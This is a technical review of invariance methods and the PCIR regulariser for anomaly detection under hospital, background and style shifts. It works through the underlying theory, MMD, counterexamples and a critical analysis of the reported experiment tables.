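Researchers used environments to find stable relationships before they applied the idea to anomaly detection. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that a variable's distribution, given all its direct causes, stays the same when someone intervenes on any other variables. They test each subset of the possible causes and select the variables common to all subsets that predict the target in the same way in every environment. In one example, the activity of the gene YMR321C was clearly more variable when experimenters had disabled other genes. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so YPL273W is a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

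This works for genes because each measured variable has a meaning of its own. A pixel does not, so a method for images has to learn its variables first. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) ask for a representation $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best choice in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e,$$

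where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. Their motivating case is a classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the best use of the background differs between the two, which marks it as unreliable.

They also work through a small regression. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target is $Y = X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect is $X_2 = Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from both variables is

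$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

When $\sigma^2$ rises from 10 to 20, the weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.91 to 0.95 and the weight on $X_1$ falls from 0.09 to 0.05. Predicting from $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. This is less accurate in training, but it still works if someone sets $X_2$ to a million. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the method's main guarantee covers linear models with sufficiently diverse environments.

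None of this applies directly to an anomaly detector. If every training label is "normal", a classifier that always outputs "normal" makes no errors in any environment, whatever the representation, so the invariance constraint doesn't rule out any representation.

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, avoid the difficulty by replacing the condition on classifiers with a requirement that the representation have the same distribution in every environment. Their method needs environment labels but no class labels. In their simplest example, three-dimensional points vary along the direction $(1,1,1)$ by the same amount in two environments, and along $(1,1,-1)$ with variance 10 in one and 2 in the other. After centring the data in each environment, the method finds the directions unaffected by variation along $(1,1,-1)$ and picks the one along which the data vary most,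 which is proportional to $(1,1,2)$. The unstable part cancels in the sum $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$ because $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.

All these conditions concern whole distributions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, ask for more. Let $X(s)$ be the input that one would have observed if some nuisance variable had taken the value $s$, with everything else unchanged. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

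$$f(X(s)) = f(X(s')) \quad \text{for all } s, s',$$

with exceptions of probability zero. For example, if $f$ predicts a film review's star rating, replacing the name of a comedy actor with that of a romantic lead should not change its prediction. Veitch and colleagues show that, when the nuisance variable is discrete, a predictor has this property exactly when it depends only on the part of the input that the nuisance variable does not influence. Carvalho and colleagues rely on this result when they assume that $Z$ depends on $X_a$ alone.

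The observable consequence of counterfactual invariance depends on the direction of causation. If the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's rating shapes the text, a counterfactually invariant predictor is independent of the nuisance variable given the label. If the input causes the label, and the label and the nuisance variable are confounded but not subject to selection, the predictor is independent of the nuisance variable without conditioning on the label. Anomaly detection is of the first type because the anomaly changes the input, as a tumour changes a slide.

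Choosing the wrong condition can make a model worse. In an experiment on clothing reviews, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a nuisance signal, then measured how often switching the signal changed the predicted rating. With a penalty based on the conditional statement, 1.4% of predictions changed. With the unconditional penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and that penalty reduced accuracy. In a second experiment, on natural text about products whose category influenced the wording, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty did. These models learned from examples of both labels, so the results are stronger evidence for the choice of condition than for a method trained only on $W=0$.

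A style variable differs from an environment label, and Veitch and colleagues call it "essentially a coincidence" that the same condition appears for both. Wang and Veitch (2022) derive the condition for environments in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. Their example is a system that screened photographs of the retina at 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the pictures. Nobody recorded those factors, but the clinic each picture came from was known. When the disease causes the picture, their theorem gives $Z \perp E$ given the label, the same condition that Carvalho and colleagues have in the confounded case.

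### Equal distributions do not guarantee invariance

By the theorem, a representation that depends only on $X_a$ must have matching distributions. The converse does not hold, because a representation may still depend on style even when its distributions match.

One possible encoder is $Z = X_a \cdot X_e$. In normal data, $X_a$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $X_e$ is $+1$ in the first training environment and $-1$ in the second. Multiplying by $-1$ only swaps the two normal values, so $Z$ has the same distribution in both environments, and any penalty on the difference between the distributions is zero. The detector stores $-1$ and $+1$ as its normal reference and scores an input by the distance from its $Z$ to the nearer value.

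| Environment | $Z$ for normal inputs | Their score | $Z$ for an anomaly with $X_a = 3$ | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $X_e = 1$ | $\pm 1$ | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Training, $X_e = -1$ | $\pm 1$ | 0 | $-3$ | 2 |
| New, $X_e = 1/3$ | $\pm 1/3$ | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

On these inputs, AUROC is 1 in both training environments and 0 in the new one, where the detector flags every normal input and misses the anomaly. No test on the training environments would have revealed this failure.

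The example also shows that the proof's assumption is stronger than the definitions require. If anomalies take the values 3 and $-3$ equally often, $Z$ satisfies both definitions of invariance for the two training environments and their two styles, even though it does not depend on $X_a$ alone.

The theorem holds for encoders that depend on $X_a$ alone, but its conditional part can fail for other encoders that satisfy the printed definition of invariance under domain shifts. If half of the slides at each hospital contain tumours, an encoder could output 0 for healthy tissue and 1 for tumours at one hospital, and the reverse at the other. Both hospitals would produce equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the encoder would meet the definition. But healthy slides would get opposite codes at the two hospitals, so $Z \perp E \mid W$ would be false.

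Carvalho and colleagues accept that matching only normal data is a limitation, but conjecture that it is sufficient when $W$ does not influence $X_e$. The product encoder is also a counterexample to this conjecture, at least without further restrictions on the encoder. In that example, style comes from the environment alone and the normal data match exactly, but the encoder maps the anomaly to 3 in one training environment and to $-3$ in the other.

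Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that the gap is general. Suppose a binary output $Y$ is independent of a binary nuisance variable and equals 0 with probability $p$. The probability that $Y$ would stay the same if the nuisance variable were switched can then be anywhere from $|1-2p|$ to 1. For $p = 1/2$, it can be anything from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, $Y$ is the sum modulo 2 of the nuisance variable and a fair coin toss, so switching the nuisance variable always flips $Y$ but leaves its distribution at fifty-fifty. The product encoder flips signs in the same way.

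They also show that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never be one of them. This matters less in practice because training does not pick models at random, and in the review experiments the right penalty did make predictions more stable. A more worrying result for images is that, in almost all discrete models, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that the nuisance variable does not influence. A new camera may change every pixel, which would leave only constant functions. This can be avoided if the pixels have a special structure that lets an encoder recover the shape of a cell exactly despite the stain. Carvalho and colleagues in effect assume such a structure when they write $X$ as the pair $(X_a, X_e)$.

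More environments would help only partly. A third training environment with $X_e = 1/3$ would rule out the product encoder, since its normal outputs there are $\pm 1/3$. It would not rule out an encoder $X_a \cdot g(X_e)$ in which $g$ equals 1 or $-1$ at all three training styles and takes other values between them. Such a function is more complicated, and training may be less likely to find it, but the theorem does not exclude it.

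Matched pairs are stronger evidence than matched distributions. If a laboratory stained the same piece of tissue in two ways, the fault would be obvious, because the product encoder would give 1 for one slide and $-1$ for the other. Wang and Veitch prove that requiring equal representations under every possible change of style that leaves the relevant features alone produces counterfactual invariance, whatever the causal graph. They add that nobody can list every such change in practice.

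A good representation should sometimes fail the test. The proof depends on there being no arrow from $E$ to $X_a$, but Carvalho and colleagues list patient cohorts among the differences between the hospitals in Camelyon17. If one hospital treats older patients and healthy tissue changes with age, the relevant features of healthy slides differ between hospitals, and so does any representation that preserves them. Arjovsky and colleagues raised this objection to matching feature distributions in 2019. In their regression example, the variance of the true cause $X_1$ doubles from one environment to the other, so a method that requires equal distributions would reject a variable it should keep.

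## How does partial conditional invariant regularisation work?

Researchers can check partial distribution invariance using only healthy slides from two hospitals. PCIR measures how much the representations of normal data differ between environments and adds that difference to the detector's training loss. It therefore needs a distance between distributions that a computer can estimate from a few dozen examples and reduce in small steps. PCIR uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as this distance.

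### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, use MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, for instance to decide whether biologists can pool two laboratories' measurements of the same type of tissue. MMD is the largest gap that any function $f$ in a class $F$ can produce between its average under $p$ and its average under $q$:

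$$\text{MMD}(p,q) = \sup_{f \in F} \big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[f(y)] \big).$$

With no limit on $F$, a sufficiently jagged function could separate any two samples that share no points. Gretton and colleagues limit $F$ by means of a kernel $k(x,y)$, which measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. $F$ then contains only functions built from the kernel and of limited size (formally, the unit ball of its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). This choice removes the search for $f$, because the squared MMD becomes a matter of average similarities:

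$$\text{MMD}^2(p,q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are independent copies of $x$ and $y$. For samples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the simplest estimator replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

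Suppose an encoder turns each slide into a single number. Two healthy slides from the old hospital become 0 and 1, and two from the new hospital become 2 and 3. With the kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, points at distances 1, 2 and 3 have similarities of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The average similarity within each hospital, counting each slide's similarity to itself, is $(1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803$. Between the hospitals it is $(0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222$. The squared MMD is therefore

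$$0.803 + 0.803 - 2 \times 0.222 \approx 1.16.$$

If a better encoder maps the two slides in each pair to 0 and 1, the average between hospitals is also 0.803 and the squared MMD is 0.

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), Gaussian kernels are characteristic and linear ones are not. The linear kernel $k(x,y) = xy$ compares only means, so it gives $\{1,2\}$ and $\{0,3\}$ an MMD of 0, whereas the Gaussian kernel above gives them a squared MMD of 0.57. The guarantee applies to whole distributions, so a small MMD on one batch of slides may just mean that the batch was too small to show a difference.

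The kernel also depends on its width, $\sigma$. Its general form is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the example used $\sigma = 1$. If the new hospital's slides were at 10 and 11, their similarity to the old ones would be almost zero. Moving them to 9 and 10 would leave the squared MMD at 1.61, so training would have almost no indication of which way to move them. A common remedy, noted in *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), is to set $\sigma$ to the median distance between all pairs of points. Here that is 9.5, and the same move then lowers the squared MMD from 0.84 to 0.72. Carvalho and colleagues mention Gaussian kernels, but they leave the kernel out of their table of settings despite announcing it in the caption.

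### The penalty and one training step

PCIR adds up the MMD between every two training environments, using only normal data:

$$\Omega_{\text{PCIR}} = \sum_{i<j} \text{MMD}(P_i, P_j), \qquad P_i = P(Z \mid W=0, E=e_i).$$

Here $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the training environments, and $P_i$ is the distribution of normal representations in environment $e_i$. Carvalho and colleagues write the sum so that it counts each pair twice, which only doubles the penalty. The full training loss is

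$$L = L_{\text{detector}} + \lambda\, \Omega_{\text{PCIR}},$$

where $L_{\text{detector}}$ is whatever loss the detector already uses, such as a reconstruction or contrastive loss, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Some recent work penalises the squared MMD instead, and so do the examples below.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw normal examples from each environment, for instance 16 healthy slides from each of two hospitals.
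2. Encode all of them with the current encoder and group the representations by hospital.
3. Compute the detector's own loss and the discrepancy between each pair of hospitals.
4. Add these up with weight $\lambda$, compute the gradient, and change the encoder slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Sampling by environment matters when one environment is rare. In Carvalho and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, only 184 of the 3,682 training images have a water background. About one in five random batches of 32, their most common batch size, would contain no such image, so the penalty could not be computed.

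A simple encoder, $Z = vX_a + wX_e$, shows what the update does. Training adjusts the weights $v$ and $w$. In healthy tissue, $X_a$ is 0 or 1. The stain $X_e$ is 0 at the old hospital and 2 at the new one.

| $v$ (tissue) | $w$ (stain) | Old hospital | New hospital | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.04 |
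| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A step from the first row that lowers $w$ to 0.95 reduces the penalty from 1.16 to 1.10, and further steps lead towards the third row. The fourth row divides both weights by ten, which removes most of the penalty even though the hospitals are as easy to tell apart as before. Recomputing the kernel's width from each batch prevents this, because the width then shrinks along with the distances.

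The penalty can only change parts of the detector that training adjusts. PatchCore's encoder is fixed, for example, so PCIR would have no effect on it. After training, the detector scores new inputs in its usual way and does not need environment labels for them.

### Cost and the number of environments

With $K$ environments there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of environments, so two hospitals give one pair and five give ten. If each environment contributes $b$ examples to a batch, the number of similarities grows roughly as $K^2b^2$. Computing them still takes little computation, since a batch of 32 images has only 496 pairs of images and encoding the images usually takes far more work.

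The number of examples per environment is the more serious constraint. If the batch stays at 32, five hospitals get about six slides each, and the estimates become noisy. The simple estimator is also biased upwards, because it counts each point's similarity to itself. For two samples of $b$ points from the same distribution, its expected value is

$$\frac{2}{b}\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]\big)$$

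instead of 0. If the average similarity is 0.5, that is about 0.06 with 16 slides per hospital and 0.17 with six. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 in their review experiments, where this bias would be negligible. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimator that leaves out the self-similarities. It can be negative: for two samples that are both $\{0,1\}$, it gives $-0.39$.

Adding environments also changes the effect of a given $\lambda$, because the sum has more terms. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (2026), which trains a classifier to recognise mosquito species by sound, avoids this by averaging over the pairs in a batch. The number of environments grows quickly when each one combines several factors. For example, five hospitals with four scanners each would make 20 environments and 190 pairs. Carvalho and colleagues regard such cases as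 an open problem.

### What "conditional" and "partial" mean

The penalty is conditional because the theorem requires $Z$ to be independent of $E$ given $W$ when $E$ and $W$ are confounded. In the earlier example, where tumours appear on 10% of slides at one hospital and 30% at the other, the ideal encoder would have a squared MMD of 0.03 if all slides were compared, but 0 if only healthy slides were compared.

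Partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR) is partial because it covers only one value of the label $W$. For a binary label, the conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues has two terms, one comparing examples with label 0 and the other examples with label 1. PCIR keeps only the first, because a detector's training data contain no anomalies.

The penalty needs to condition on $W$ only if there is confounding. When every training slide is healthy, the penalty uses the same slides and has the same value with or without conditioning, so researchers cannot tell from training whether there is confounding. This also means they do not have to choose between the two versions, a choice that mattered a great deal in the review experiments. Checking whether the condition also holds for anomalous slides would require labelled anomalies from at least two environments.

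Wang and Veitch discuss another condition, that the label should be independent of the environment given the representation. When all the labels are "normal", every encoder satisfies this condition, as with invariant risk minimisation.

### Choosing the weight

If $\lambda$ is too small, the representations still differ between environments. If it is too large, the encoder can collapse and give every input nearly the same representation. Suppose training could produce any of three encoders, with the following losses. The tissue-only encoder still has a small penalty of 0.02, perhaps because of sampling noise or because one hospital has older patients.

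| Encoder | Detector loss | Penalty | Total, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Total, $\lambda = 1$ | Total, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and stain | 0.2 | 1.16 | **0.21** | 1.36 | 116.2 |
| Tissue only | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | **0.32** | 2.3 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.0** |

At $\lambda = 100$, the constant encoder has the lowest total loss because it is the only one whose penalty is exactly zero. The simple estimator's bias also pushes training towards a constant encoder, because the bias shrinks as representations move closer together, even when the environments already match.

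Only the detector's own loss can discourage collapse, so the choice of detector matters. A constant encoder would do badly on a contrastive loss, which pushes different images apart, but it can minimise a loss that only rewards closeness to a centre.

Carvalho and colleagues saw both failures when they plotted representations of two digits on three background colours. The representations were still separated by colour at $\lambda = 0$ and had lost information at $\lambda = 150$. In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments, a classifier with too strong a penalty made the same prediction for every input. The right penalty weight also depends on the kernel, the number of environments and the scale of the detector's loss, so a weight that works for one detector may not suit another.

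### Why MMD and not another distance?

Carvalho and colleagues rejected the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, as "computationally intractable in general". This is too strong for small batches. *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2023) gives a running time of $O(n^3 \log n)$ for an exact solution with $n$ samples and $O(n^2)$ per iteration for the approximate Sinkhorn algorithm, which is manageable for 16 slides per hospital.

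A better argument for MMD is that it needs fewer samples. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) gives an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for MMD and $1/n^{1/d}$ for the plain Wasserstein distance, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the dimension. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples for MMD and $2^d$ times as many for the Wasserstein distance. For a ten-dimensional representation, $2^d$ is 1,024, and most encoders produce hundreds of dimensions. Sinkhorn divergences, which smooth the transport problem, fall between the two and approach an MMD as the smoothing increases.

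Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has a different problem. Because it compares the two probability densities at each point, it is infinite if one distribution puts probability where the other has none. Suppose every slide from the old hospital has representation 0 and every slide from the new one has representation $\delta$. KL divergence is infinite for every $\delta \neq 0$, so it doesn't decrease as the hospitals' representations get closer. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation distance stay constant until $\delta$ reaches 0. The squared MMD with $\sigma = 1$ is $2(1 - e^{-\delta^2/2})$, which falls smoothly from 0.79 at $\delta = 1$ to 0.01 at $\delta = 0.1$. Carvalho and colleagues reject KL because they expect this kind of instability with image data, which often occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space.

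Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to identify the environment from the representation. The encoder is trained to make this harder. *An Adversarial Zero-Shot Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses this method on network traffic from connected devices. It reverses the gradient passed from the discriminator to the encoder, so the encoder's updates make the environment harder to identify. MMD resembles a discriminator whose optimal function has a closed form. In the example with slides at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the function that best separates the hospitals is proportional to a slide's average similarity to the old hospital minus its average similarity to the new one. This difference equals 0.73, 0.43, $-0.43$ and $-0.73$ at the four points. A trained discriminator can learn differences that a fixed kernel barely detects,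 but researchers have to keep the two competing networks in balance.

Veitch and colleagues say that adversarial methods would also work in principle, and that they chose MMD for concreteness. Some systems use both. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) adds an MMD penalty to adversarial training, which may align two machines' data overall but miss finer differences. The method still needs a third loss, because neither penalty adjusts the decision boundary to the new machine's normal condition.

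Covariance matching is simpler. *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes the best-known version, CORAL, among its baselines. CORAL aligns how features vary and how they vary together, without a kernel or second network. But the pairs $\{0,1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ have the same variance, so a penalty on covariances alone would be zero even though the hospitals' values don't overlap. Matching the means as well would penalise this difference but still miss differences in the shape of the distributions.

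### Is matching normal data enough?

The penalty does not directly constrain $P(Z \mid W=1, E=e)$, the distribution of anomalies in each environment. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that this does not matter when $W$ does not influence $X_e$. They base the conjecture on the case of digits on coloured backgrounds, with one digit as the normal class. They argue that an encoder that learns to ignore the background of that digit should ignore it for other digits too.

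The condition on $W$ makes sense. If anomalies come in the same styles as normal data, the encoder has at least been trained on those styles. But if tumours take up the stain differently from healthy tissue, they may have colours that appear in no healthy slide, and nothing in training would have taught the encoder to ignore them.

For the simple encoder $Z = vX_a + wX_e$, the conjecture is true. When healthy tissue is the same at both hospitals but the average stain differs, their mean representations can match only if $w = 0$, and then the stain has no effect on tumours either. A neural network can treat normal and anomalous inputs differently, however. Consider

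$$Z = X_a + \max(0, X_a - 1)\, X_e.$$

For healthy tissue, where $X_a$ is 0 or 1, the second term vanishes, so the representation is $X_a$ under every stain and the penalty is zero. A tumour with $X_a = 3$ is represented as $3 + 2X_e$. If the detector scores inputs by their distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, the tumour scores 2 when $X_e = 0$ and 6 when $X_e = 2$. When $X_e = -1$, it scores 0 and the detector misses it. More environments would have ruled out some versions of the earlier product encoder, but no number of them can rule out this one if they contain only healthy slides. The conjecture therefore needs a further assumption about the encoders that training finds, for example that they handle style the same way for all inputs.

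Experiments with classifiers give some reason to doubt that assumption. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied changes such as lighting and background that affect all classes alike. Networks trained on a few large classes and many small ones were much less invariant on the small classes, even when the researchers balanced the data. Anomalies are an extreme case because they have no training examples. However, these networks did not use an MMD penalty, and an encoder pretrained on millions of varied photographs may already handle lighting and colour in much the same way whether or not the detector has seen the object before.

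## What did the experiments on this regulariser find?

Carvalho and colleagues added PCIR to six existing detectors and compared each with its unmodified version, running both with five random seeds. Two of the six are reverse distillation and the mean-shifted contrastive method of Reiss and Hoshen, called Mean-Shifted below. The other four are:

- STFPM, a teacher-student method that compares features at several depths of the network;
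- CFA, which adapts pretrained features so that normal patches lie close to the entries of a memory bank;
- CSI, which trains an encoder by contrastive learning and uses heavily altered copies of normal images, such as rotated ones, as stand-ins for anomalies;
- Red PANDA, which uses labels for nuisance factors, such as the environment, to remove those factors from the representation.

Red PANDA uses environment labels even without PCIR, while the other five get them only through the penalty. Red PANDA's results are therefore the best evidence on whether the penalty adds anything beyond access to the labels.

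All the figures below are AUROC within a single test environment or averages of such figures, and one point is 0.01.

### Tissue from unseen hospitals

For Camelyon17, the detectors were trained on 100,810 healthy tissue patches from two hospitals or 151,280 from three, and tested on data from the training hospitals and the remaining ones. The table shows average AUROC without and with PCIR.

| Detector | Two training hospitals: seen | Two training hospitals: unseen | Three training hospitals: unseen |
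|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.867 → 0.871 | 0.771 → 0.795 | 0.753 → 0.771 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.869 → 0.885 | 0.745 → 0.773 | 0.709 → 0.715 |
| CFA | 0.657 → 0.663 | 0.537 → 0.555 | 0.601 → 0.603 |
| Mean-Shifted | 0.756 → 0.786 | 0.712 → 0.773 | 0.715 → 0.739 |
| CSI | 0.601 → 0.650 | 0.535 → 0.601 | 0.556 → 0.618 |
| Red PANDA | 0.763 → 0.765 | 0.654 → 0.738 | 0.696 → 0.761 |

With two training hospitals, Red PANDA improved most. Its AUROC rose from 0.64–0.67 to 0.73–0.74 in the three unseen hospitals and hardly changed in the seen ones. One would expect this if the penalty removes information about the hospital and little else. Mean-Shifted's AUROC rose from 0.70–0.73 to 0.77–0.78 in the unseen hospitals, slightly above its score in the seen hospitals without the penalty.

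The other results are weaker. With PCIR, reverse distillation gained 6 points in one unseen hospital and 3 in another, but went from 0.723 to 0.718 in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. It still did 11 points worse in unseen hospitals than in seen ones, compared with 12 without PCIR. CFA was close to random guessing in the unseen hospitals with or without PCIR.

The choice of detector mattered about as much as the penalty. STFPM without PCIR averaged 0.771 in unseen hospitals, almost the same as Mean-Shifted with PCIR. A laboratory using Mean-Shifted could have gained about as much by switching to STFPM as by adding PCIR, without knowing which hospital each slide came from.

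The gains may be uneven because PCIR cannot remove the stain from the fixed teacher in STFPM and reverse distillation, so the stain can still affect the score. However, reverse distillation gained more than any other detector on Waterbirds, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Every detector's average gain from PCIR in unseen hospitals was smaller with three training hospitals than with two. Mean-Shifted's gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.5, and CFA's from 1.8 to 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test hospitals. A third training hospital might have been expected to help PCIR, because it rules out more encoders that match the first two hospitals by accident. One possible cause of the smaller gains is that CFA used batches of 16 images, which leaves about five per hospital for estimating the MMD. Another is that a detector trained on three hospitals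 may already tolerate more stains without the penalty.

If hospital 3 is the same hospital in both sets of results, adding its healthy slides to the training data lowered AUROC there for five of the six unmodified detectors. Mean-Shifted, for example, fell from 0.731 to 0.681. Training on a hospital's healthy slides should normally improve detection there, so the numbering may have changed between the experiments.

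These AUROC figures are calculated within single hospitals, so they do not measure whether a threshold chosen at the old hospitals would work at a new one. If PCIR works as intended, that threshold should give about the same false-alarm rate at the new hospital. The experiments could therefore have missed much of the penalty's practical benefit, or failed to detect that it has none.

### Birds on a rare background

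The normal class in the Waterbirds experiment was land birds, not water birds as Carvalho and colleagues write. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on classifiers that rely on backgrounds, confirms this by reporting 3,498 land birds on land and 184 on water in the training set.

The mistake is probably only in the description. If the test labels had also been reversed, a detector that had learned what land birds look like would tend to have an AUROC below 0.5, but the published values are all above 0.6.

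| Detector | Land backgrounds | Water backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.699 → 0.724 | 0.630 → 0.698 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.673 → 0.734 | 0.617 → 0.723 |
| CFA | 0.752 → 0.785 | 0.705 → 0.759 |
| Mean-Shifted | 0.683 → 0.731 | 0.629 → 0.726 |
| CSI | 0.671 → 0.692 | 0.626 → 0.674 |
| Red PANDA | 0.732 → 0.742 | 0.691 → 0.721 |

PCIR raised AUROC for all six detectors on both land and water backgrounds. The detectors scored 4 to 7 points lower on water than on land without PCIR, which reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 3 points.

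These results are the most consistent in the study, but they involve a milder shift than a new hospital would. Carvalho and colleagues call the test on water backgrounds out-of-distribution, but 5% of the training images have such backgrounds, so the environment is rare in training rather than unseen.

Some of the improvement could also come from the training batches, which PCIR requires to include both backgrounds. If they contained equal numbers of each, every bird on water would have appeared 19 times as often as every bird on land. This repetition could improve the detector on water backgrounds even without the regulariser. Training the unmodified detector on the same batches would separate the two effects, but the published results do not include that comparison.

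Runs also varied more here than on Camelyon17. Mean-Shifted's result on water with PCIR is 0.726 ± 0.052. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, its gain of 0.097 has a standard error of about 0.03 and is unlikely to be due to chance. Red PANDA's gain of 0.030 on water is about twice its standard error, but its gain of 0.010 on land is smaller than its standard error and could easily be noise.

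### Digits and clothes with altered style

For the third group of experiments, Carvalho and colleagues used DiagViB-6 to create two training environments that differed in every factor. They tested the detectors on images with zero to four changes, adding new settings of hue, texture, lightness and position in that order. For MNIST, they treated one digit as normal and all others as anomalies. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, they treated one class as normal and another as anomalous.

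The preprint's MNIST table is unusable because it is identical to the Camelyon17 table for two training hospitals, in all 60 averages and all 60 ± figures. The numbers almost certainly belong to Camelyon17. They include results for CFA, which Carvalho and colleagues say they could not get to work on DiagViB-6. If the numbers were MNIST results, they would also show five of the six unmodified detectors improving when the hue changed, whereas Carvalho and colleagues report that performance fell as changes accumulated. The remaining evidence on MNIST consists of bar charts and curves.

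The Fashion-MNIST table has its own numbers and, as expected, omits CFA:

| Detector | No change | New hue | All four factors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.752 → 0.733 | 0.530 → 0.601 | 0.516 → 0.546 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.737 → 0.740 | 0.660 → 0.689 | 0.543 → 0.564 |
| Mean-Shifted | 0.751 → 0.764 | 0.701 → 0.742 | 0.643 → 0.703 |
| CSI | 0.691 → 0.681 | 0.629 → 0.661 | 0.542 → 0.599 |
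| Red PANDA | 0.729 → 0.715 | 0.693 → 0.690 | 0.614 → 0.642 |

A new hue alone reduced the unmodified STFPM almost to chance, even though its training images came in two hues. PCIR recovered 7 of the 22 points STFPM lost. After all four changes, STFPM was close to chance both with the penalty (0.546) and without it (0.516).

Mean-Shifted did much better. After all four changes, it kept 57% of its margin above chance without PCIR and 77% with it. The experiments tested only one pair of classes, so some of these differences may be specific to that pair.

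Carvalho and colleagues say that PCIR improves robustness more when researchers alter the style factors directly than when the data come from different hospitals. The usable tables do not clearly support this. For the five detectors tested on both benchmarks, the average gain was 3.8 points over the four altered versions of Fashion-MNIST, while in unseen hospitals it was 5.3 points with two training hospitals and 3.5 with three. The starting levels differ, so these averages do not prove the opposite either.

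In the same setting, PCIR also did better than encoders pretrained to be invariant.

### How the tables compare with the claims

The text reports the improvements as percentage ranges but does not make clear whether these are AUROC points or relative increases. The tables also show improvement overall, but their figures do not quite match the ranges under either interpretation. The last two columns show the smallest and largest average gain of any detector under the shifted conditions.

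| Experiment | Stated range | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, two training hospitals | 2–8% | 1.8–8.3 | 3–13% |
| Camelyon17, three training hospitals | 2–8% | 0.2–6.5 | 0.2–11% |
| Waterbirds, water backgrounds | 5–15% | 3.0–10.6 | 4–17% |

If the stated range means percentage points, it is about right for Camelyon17 with two training hospitals. With three training hospitals, CFA, reverse distillation and STFPM all gained less than the stated minimum of 2 points. An appendix gives a broader range for the increase in mean AUROC, from 2.5% to 20%. Even when each test environment is considered separately, the largest relative gain in the usable tables is 18%, for CSI in one of the hospitals.

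According to the same appendix, the improvement held for every model and every shifted environment. Three entries in the tables contradict this. STFPM and reverse distillation each scored lower with PCIR in one unseen hospital, and Red PANDA scored lower with it on Fashion-MNIST with a new hue. All three drops are half a point or less, so it is fair to say that PCIR sometimes made no difference.

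Average performance under familiar conditions also rose in 19 of 23 cases, counting each detector in each experiment as one case. The largest average gain was 6.1 points, for reverse distillation on land backgrounds. Carvalho and colleagues describe the improvement as surprising and suggest that an encoder that ignores style is less affected by random variation in it. This is plausible for Waterbirds, where forests differ from one another in ways unrelated to the bird.

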